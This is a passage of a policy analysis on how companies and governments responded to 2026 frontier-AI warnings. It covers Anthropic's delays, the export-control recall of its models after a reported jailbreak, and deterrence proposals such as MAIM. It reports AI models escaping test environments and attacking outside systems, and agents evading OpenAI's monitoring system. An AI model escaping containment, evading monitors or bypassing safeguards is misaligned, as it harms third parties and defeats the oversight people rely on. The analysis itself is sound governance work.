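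Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the decision was proactive and not a reaction to an incident. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. It would try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help train others. Amodei proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

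The delay is evidence against the view that Anthropic would never slow down alone, and it shows that a company can act on a warning by making a new decision. It is weaker evidence about what Anthropic would do if a rival were about to overtake it. The company chose the length of the delay, can change it, and announced it less than two weeks after raising more than $81 billion from investors. Its shares rose by about 7% that morning, but that is little evidence of how investors would respond to a year-long pause.

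In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that development has to slow down. He prefers pauses in training to limits on computing power because a pause gives companies a reason to finish their safeguards. Johnson reports that Amodei would like a new law to let a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted. This would take the decision away from the company, but the centre would still need access to the company's evidence.

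### Escape clauses at OpenAI and Google

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

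The February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework is looser. Google describes some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, because they would do much less good if only one company used them. Google's adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones, but Google does not say how many would be enough.

These clauses work somewhat like the waivers in sanctions law, except that the company bound by the rule also grants the waiver. OpenAI's version better protects against companies weakening their safeguards in response to one another. If every company had to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the competitor it was responding to, none could use a competitor's weak safeguards as a reason to match them. The requirement to announce the change also gives employees, customers and officials a chance to object.

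OpenAI starts with a requirement and may relax it if a competitor behaves badly, whereas Anthropic's current policy imposes its strictest duties only when Anthropic has a clear lead or all the relevant competitors behave well. Under either policy, one careless company with a good enough model can free the others from much of what they promised. No company can fix this by improving its own promises, which is a fairly strong argument for government rules that apply to all of them.

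### Fifty-six days to an executive order

Governments received their own warning on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations. The American government responded over the next three months.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview |
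| 22 May | Politico publishes a leaked draft of an executive order |
| Late May | The White House abruptly postpones the signing |
| 2 June | President Trump signs the order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic turns them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 |
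| 30 June | The department lifts the remaining restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 is available again worldwide |

Detection took almost no time because Anthropic had announced what the model could do. The government spent the 56 days between that announcement and the order working out a response. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House called off the signing in May after it had invited leading AI executives. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the final text was nearly identical to the leaked draft.

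One of the few changes between the draft and the signed order shortened the government's early access to AI models. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that the draft would have given the government a model up to 90 days before its developer released it to other trusted partners. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30. The president also added the commerce secretary to the officials who must be consulted.

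The order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for early access by 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). It did not restrict any model, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that it expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or advance approval. The deadline was 116 days after the Mythos announcement, while Anthropic took 63 days to release the next generation.

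Officials could have saved some of this time with a draft on file. They once had part of one in President Biden's 2023 order, which set up a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of safety tests on powerful models, but Trump rescinded the order in his first week back in office. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* argues that the government lost tools for finding the kind of risk that alarmed it in 2026 as a result of the rescission.

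But a draft would not have settled whether to act. The administration had promised to keep AI companies free of regulation, and the late postponement seems due more to hesitation than to a lack of lawyers. Preparation could have shortened the drafting much more than the disagreement, as with European oil sanctions in 2022.

### Three days to an export order

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and offered Mythos 5, which had the same underlying abilities but fewer safeguards, to a restricted group. An American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The jailbreak reportedly gave access to the model's ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. The Wall Street Journal traced the warning to Andy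 Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon.

On 12 June, three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. The department can use such a letter to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for specified exports, without writing a general regulation or publishing the letter. Officials had used this power fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers.

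The letter to Anthropic went much further, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company could not identify which customers were foreign nationals at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. A Bloomberg report, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), called the order unprecedented.

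A standing legal power had saved the government weeks, but nobody had publicly defined when officials should use it on an AI model or how much it should cover. Even the legal basis was unclear at first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* named the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source and described its provisions on weapons of mass destruction. Mayer Brown later identified two other grounds, one covering emerging technologies and one covering foreign military intelligence.

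Both were open to challenge. The department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was generally not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests some legislators thought the existing law did not cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

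### Was the alarm justified?

The security case for the restriction was that hostile users might already be getting around the safeguards, and every day of access gave them more time. Officials could easily lift a restriction, but the harm from a stolen database or a damaged power system may be hard to undo. If two weeks without the models did a tenth as much harm as the attacks the models might enable, about a 10% chance of such attacks was enough to justify acting. According to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the administration had also tried the milder step of asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but Amodei had resisted.

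Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and that other companies' models had similar weaknesses. It did not think the jailbreak justified recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people used. If other models were equally vulnerable, restricting one company's would not have removed much of the danger. Allied governments that used Mythos to find flaws in their own critical systems also lost that defence.

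The EIN Presswire press release *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as wanting officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the order a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI, though he thought Anthropic had invited controls by asking for them so often.

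There is little evidence that the government was pursuing a vendetta against Anthropic. The warning came from another company, and on 26 June OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to release its new models to a small group first. Anthropic, however, received an order rather than a request. Because the government never published its evidence, outsiders could not tell whether it treated Anthropic differently because of the danger or because of its dispute with the company.

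They also can't tell whether the alarm was false. The restrictions ended after 18 days, which could mean either that Anthropic and the government fixed a serious problem or that the problem was small. Bove reports that Anthropic agreed to give federal testers its models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a playbook for responding to them.

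That scale would have been more useful on 12 June, when the two sides could have argued about a measurement if they had had a severity threshold. If officials had also prepared an option for limiting a model to trusted organisations, they might have started with the arrangement they reached two weeks later. Like the DEFCON 3 alert of 2001, the export order was quick because it was already available, but it covered far more than the problem seemed to require, and narrowing it was slow.

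Early access might have prevented the recall, because testers would have had 30 days to look for the jailbreak before customers relied on the model. The framework still has no public trigger. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

### The July incident in Washington and Brussels

By the time OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment, they had already attacked outside organisations. No government was watching that environment, so detection depended on OpenAI and the victims. In October METR reported on the system OpenAI was using to monitor its AI agents on the day of the disclosure. Outside researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid the system, and some training runs were not monitored when the researchers began testing. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to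 those runs for its most capable models.

Johnson writes that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also got out of test environments that summer, in some cases hacking into real systems.

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. On 4 December, 136 days after the disclosure, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority, so doubt about that authority may have caused part of the delay.

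In September the White House agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents and issued an accord that recommended embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Neither step was an inquiry into what had happened at OpenAI. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, said that month that AI regulation would be a priority for a Democratic majority. His party won a majority in November, but it does not take office until January 2027.

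A reported jailbreak of Fable 5 had led to an order within three days of the model's release, while the real escape in July led to months of questions and plans. One likely reason is that customers were still using Fable 5, so officials could shut it off, but the July attack was over by the time they could respond. Export controls also fit a product better than an accident inside a laboratory.

Officials in both capitals would have gained most from deciding their first step in advance. A rule could require a company to preserve its records and admit investigators within a week of any escape that reached outside computers. Officials would not first have to decide whether the company had broken the law or how dangerous its models were. If such a rule had applied in Brussels from 2 August, the Commission could have had answers up to two months before its first known questions to the company.

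## Committing in advance against a rival's AI project

In June 2026 one letter from the commerce secretary was enough to take two of Anthropic's models offline, but no American official has that authority over a laboratory in Beijing. A government can inspect, fine or close a company on its own territory, and its courts will usually back the order. It can only warn a foreign rival, withhold things its project needs, make the project more expensive, or damage it, and the rival can respond to each of these steps with one of its own.

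The fastest ways to stop a foreign project are also the most likely to start a war. The entries below are rough judgements and assume that officials have already prepared each response.

| Response | Time to affect the project | Risk of escalation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic warning | Hours to deliver, but it may change nothing | Low | May reveal what the sender's spies know |
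| Cutting off cloud computing abroad | Days | Low to moderate | Does not touch computers in the rival's own country |
| Chip controls | Months to years | Low to moderate, mostly through trade | Existing chips keep working |
| Financial sanctions | Days to impose, months to hurt | Moderate | Also harm the countries imposing them |
| Cyber sabotage | Minutes if agents already have access, otherwise months | High | May fail, spread or come to light |
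| Physical attack | Hours to days | Very high, up to nuclear war | Researchers and copies of the model may survive |

Suppose a project has 100,000 advanced chips and buys 10,000 more each month. If a ban stopped all sales, the project would have 100,000 chips after six months instead of 160,000, but it could still do everything it could do when the ban began. Chip controls therefore suit an early trigger. The United States has already used part of this threat against China by restricting sales of advanced chips since October 2022. It cannot threaten to impose controls that are already in force, though it could offer to relax them.

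Sanctions depend on allies. Western governments took months to agree on sanctions against Russian oil in 2022. They would probably find it harder to agree on sanctioning China, because its economy is several times as large as Russia's and they trade far more with it.

### The proposal to threaten sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of sabotage to deter any state from racing for dominant AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of Mutual Assured Destruction.

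A state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would have to expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists the possible steps: covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The clearest ground for acting would be an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja define in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from AI that helps human researchers.

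Under MAIM, a state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival finishes it, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. The threat can work even if nobody finds out who carried out the sabotage, because the rival still loses the training run.

The best argument for MAIM is that states would do much of what it describes anyway. If one country seemed about to gain weapons that nobody could resist, its rivals would look for ways to stop it, even without a written doctrine. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to agree on warnings and graduated steps first, so that they do not begin with a missile strike. The threat does not depend on trust, and even an ally might want to stop a project whose builders could lose control of it. Large data centres are also hard to hide or bury, and in 2025 security at most AI companies was poor.

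MAIM could help even if it didn't stop every project. A state that feared sabotage might choose slower methods, shift money from research to protection, or accept inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would agree to a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations.

### Whether anyone would see a sprint in time

A threat to stop a sprint for superintelligence only works if someone notices the sprint. Spies can count chips, data centres and electricity purchases. Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) warns that better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much and are much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had cost far less than its American rivals.

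Analysts could raise a false alarm or miss a real advance. In one of Arnold's examples, American analysts see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is sprinting, when it is really preparing a national cloud service. In another, they fail to notice a powerful new model design.

Anthropic's experience suggests that the problem is even harder. Even with all the internal data, its staff may have taken nearly four months to recognise that the company had crossed its own threshold. A foreign intelligence service would have only fragments of that data, though it might steal the company's conclusion once staff had reached one.

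Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spying on rivals' technology is the ordinary work of intelligence agencies, and that inspections would help. MIRI considers the reliance on inspections circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. To avoid this problem, a state might have to threaten something unrelated to the suspected project, which would look a lot like blackmail.

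The time available is also in dispute. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections say a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a takeoff in minutes, hours or days. If a rival needs four months to detect a recursion and two more to agree on what it means, it would have six months left to act if the recursion takes a year, and no time left if it takes six months.

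### Where to draw the line

Companies hand over research to AI gradually, so there may be no day that clearly marks the start of recursive self-improvement. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this a salami-slicing problem and contrast it with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. Because the last human tasks limit the speed of the whole project, it might also seem almost fully automated for a year and then speed up sharply, with little change visible to outsiders.

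Hendrycks and Khoja do not think a precise line is necessary. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a devastating cyberattack on infrastructure, without saying how severe it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts also enforce laws that use vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a term as loose as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be useless, and they expect governments to clarify the limits by talking to each other.

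The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing. An attacker who is unsure where the line is can stay well away from it by leaving the grid alone, but an AI company would have to give up tools its programmers already use every day to keep the same distance from automated research.

MIRI would move the line much earlier, to manufacturing advanced chips or gathering large amounts of computing power in one place. Inspectors could check both more easily, and a violation would leave time to respond. But such a line would hold back useful AI as well as dangerous AI, and governments would have to accept that loss before having proof of the danger. MIRI, which favours an international halt, is more willing to accept the loss than most governments seem to be.

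### What sabotage would achieve

MIRI points out that developers watch a training run closely, so they might notice interference and return to an earlier saved copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11% of a project's chips, a six-month training run would take about three weeks longer.

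In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. The players were guessing at the effects, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the Stuxnet figure. Physical attacks would do more damage, but Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

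The threat of delay is a poor deterrent when success would be extremely valuable, though delay may still be worth something, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue. Suppose a government values a successful sprint at 100 and would lose 10 if saboteurs ruined it. The sprint has a positive expected value unless the chance of successful sabotage reaches about 91% (100/110). If failure also brought wider attacks that did the government another 90 in damage, that threshold would fall to 50%.

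This is roughly why MIRI expects the threat to gradually shift from disrupting the project towards punishing the country. Cautious leaders might give up at a lower risk, but leaders who feared a rival would succeed first might accept a higher one.

Success also depends on how well the projects protect themselves. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival states to see its progress and sabotage it. If companies closed the gaps that hackers use, missiles would be the only remaining means of sabotage, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable. Companies already have good reasons to close those gaps. Anthropic's six-week delay in November was partly to protect its newest model from theft.

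### Whether leaders would give the order

The state making the threat may itself be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders considering an attack on an American data centre would have to weigh a possible future defeat against a war that might start that week. Most governments also regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war.

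Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and they compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when its nuclear sites were bombed in June 2025.

A country's reason to fight over a rival's AI project depends largely on how decisive AI would be. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, because submarines could still hide and bombs could reach a city without a missile. If that is right, the country that falls behind keeps its most important protection and has much less reason to start a war over a training run. Mueller, another contributor, adds that leaders will act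 on what they believe about AI, even if Fearon is right about what it can do.

The threat could also push a rival to attack first or to speed up its project in secret. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, and so decides to attack first. Mazarr repeats an earlier RAND warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He adds that a country which reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to block it, which would give countries a reason to work faster and more secretly.

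Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race creates these dangers with or without MAIM. That is probably true of some of them, since a country that feared defeat would be tempted to strike even if nobody had published a doctrine. But an announced threat gives the rival a new reason to hide its work, guard its data centres and look for the people preparing to attack them.

Chinese leaders may not see the race this way. Mueller suggests that they might let American companies take the lead and then copy them, in which case sabotage would destroy what they hoped to steal. Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

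A standing promise to attack a rival's AI project would need good intelligence, a clear threshold for attacking and effective weapons all at once, and there is little evidence for any of the three. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) therefore looks more useful as a description of the temptation to attack than as a commitment to do so. The parts most worth keeping are the talks about which activities each side fears and the gradual first steps.

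### Indicators tied to milder responses

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, published a less dramatic proposal in 2026, after Anthropic disclosed what Claude Mythos Preview could do. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino propose that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, set up a team to track rivals' computing power, models, research, experts and official thinking about AI. The office would draw up indicators with the national cyber director and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. Officials would then work with the National Security Council to tie the indicators to defined responses, such as stronger export controls or more spending on automated cyber defence.

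The memo does not choose the indicators or the thresholds. An invented version might begin like this:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|
| Several large data centres stop serving outside customers | Repairs, or a new contract | Collect more intelligence |
| Leading researchers stop publishing and move to one site | A merger | Hold a joint review within three days |
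| Stolen test results put a model near the American frontier | The test questions were in its training data | Speed up repairs to software in hospitals and power companies |
| Two independent sources report that AI runs most of a laboratory's research | Staff are exaggerating to win funds | Suspend new chip licences for 30 days |

None of these responses requires Washington to know what Beijing intends. They also work without changing Beijing's mind, so officials could keep the list secret to make the responses harder to evade. MAIM's threat cannot be secret, since a rival has to know about it to be deterred.

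The proposal's weak point is that chip controls take time to have an effect. The controls would also cost American companies sales, which could make them hard to sustain. Congress needed only two months to start dismantling the Glenn Amendment's penalties once they threatened wheat exports. Defensive spending should be easier to sustain because it also helps against criminals and other states.

Officials can use American AI progress to estimate, without spying, when a Chinese model will gain a dangerous new ability. Rosen and Covino put Chinese AI about seven to eight months behind the American frontier, so when an American model shows such an ability, officials can assume that a Chinese model will have it within that time. Counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026, defenders would have had until November or December to repair their systems. China could get the ability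 sooner if it found its own route or if somebody stole the American model, so officials should treat the estimated date as a deadline for being ready and not assume they are safe until then.

### Which decisions to make beforehand

A rule could safely require officials to collect more intelligence, tell allies, tighten security at the country's own AI companies and call in experts. Rosen and Covino propose a reserve of experts who already have security clearances, and an emergency council that would assemble them when an incident crossed a set level of severity. Sending a diplomatic question could also be nearly automatic, as long as someone first checked that it would not expose a spy.

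Temporary trade measures are well suited to delegation. For example, the commerce secretary might have authority to suspend chip licences or cut off a suspected project's cloud computing for 30 days, after which the measure would end unless the president renewed it. Decisions on broad financial sanctions should stay with leaders, because such sanctions would affect the whole economy and need allies' agreement.

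Cyber operations are harder to divide into preparation and attack. Attackers have to enter a network long before they can damage it, and a rival who finds them cannot easily tell whether they came to spy or to destroy. Leaders should therefore approve the initial entry as well as the attack. NSPM-13 delegates authority for some military cyber operations, but outsiders cannot tell whether it would cover an attack on a rival's AI project.

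Speed seems to be the best argument for delegating sabotage. But if a recursion takes months, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, the president has time to decide. If it takes days, only a delegated or automatic attack would be quick enough, and nobody would have had time to check the evidence for starting a war. Decisions about physical attacks should therefore stay with leaders. Officials can still prepare and rehearse options, including ways to stop partway.

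### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to establish a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which nearly matched except in what they called the subject. The White House used "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text said AI. The dialogue was to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and the next meeting was due by November.

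Neither China nor the US promised to limit an AI project or admit inspectors. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two countries did agree to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

In November, Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account said AI should remain under human control. Neither country is known to have adopted MAIM or promised not to attack the other's AI projects.

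The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American model escaped from a test environment, as several did in the summer of 2026, and attacked a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect the American military. American officials could quickly call to explain what had happened, which could help both sides stop the model. But Chinese officials would have to believe them, and a government planning sabotage could also claim it was an accident.

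The channel will be more useful if the governments decide beforehand what counts as an incident, who must call, and how soon. They also need to practise using it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A rule that someone must at least answer would be a modest automatic trigger, and a false alarm would do almost no harm.

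### A promise of restraint

The leading country could also commit in advance not to use AI to threaten its rivals' survival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether anyone would believe this promise from the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja assume not. They say Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances about superintelligence.

Patell and Guest agree that the hardest case, a country that wants to dominate others, is very hard. Such a country would have every reason to promise restraint until it was strong enough to break its word, and by then damage to its reputation might hardly matter. They call this the power shift problem. Most attempts to prove sincerity by spending money fail for the same reason, because an aggressive government would gladly spend the same amount to avoid an attack while it gained strength.

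Intentions can change too. The United States joined the Iran nuclear agreement under one president and left it under the next. Even a rival that fully trusted the current American government might worry about its successor, or about how gaining great power would change the current leaders.

Stronger promises would change what the leading country could do or what it would gain by cheating. It could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word, though they would have to be worth more to it than domination. Or it could build AI that refused to help attack another country's sovereignty. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would have to verify both that the known models had this limit and that no secret model lacked it. Even a harmless-looking model might help scientists invent a weapon that worked without AI.

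In practice the promise may not have to be so strong, because rivals are also uncertain about other things. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that AI could give any country overwhelming power, a 60% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that Washington would then use it to destroy their government. The combined chance of disaster is 12%. If the leaders thought that disaster ten times as bad as a war to prevent it, they would consider war when the chance exceeded 10%. A promise that halved the last estimate, from 40% to 20%, would lower the chance of disaster to 6%.

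Those numbers are invented, but they show why an imperfect promise can be worth making. Regular talks would help by renewing the promise and letting each side notice when the other stopped believing in it. Mazarr also proposes that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. That would address the leading country's fear of a strike, while the first promise addresses the trailing country's fear of domination.

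Mazarr does not expect pledges to be enough and puts most weight on resilience, including dispersed and well-protected data centres, better cybersecurity and practice at recovering from disasters. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disable and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, regardless of which country is ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja would object to some of this, because they want AI projects to remain vulnerable and think a heavily protected one would cause panic. Protecting hospitals, power grids and nuclear command systems avoids most of that objection, because it makes a country less afraid of a broken promise without making its own AI project harder to stop.
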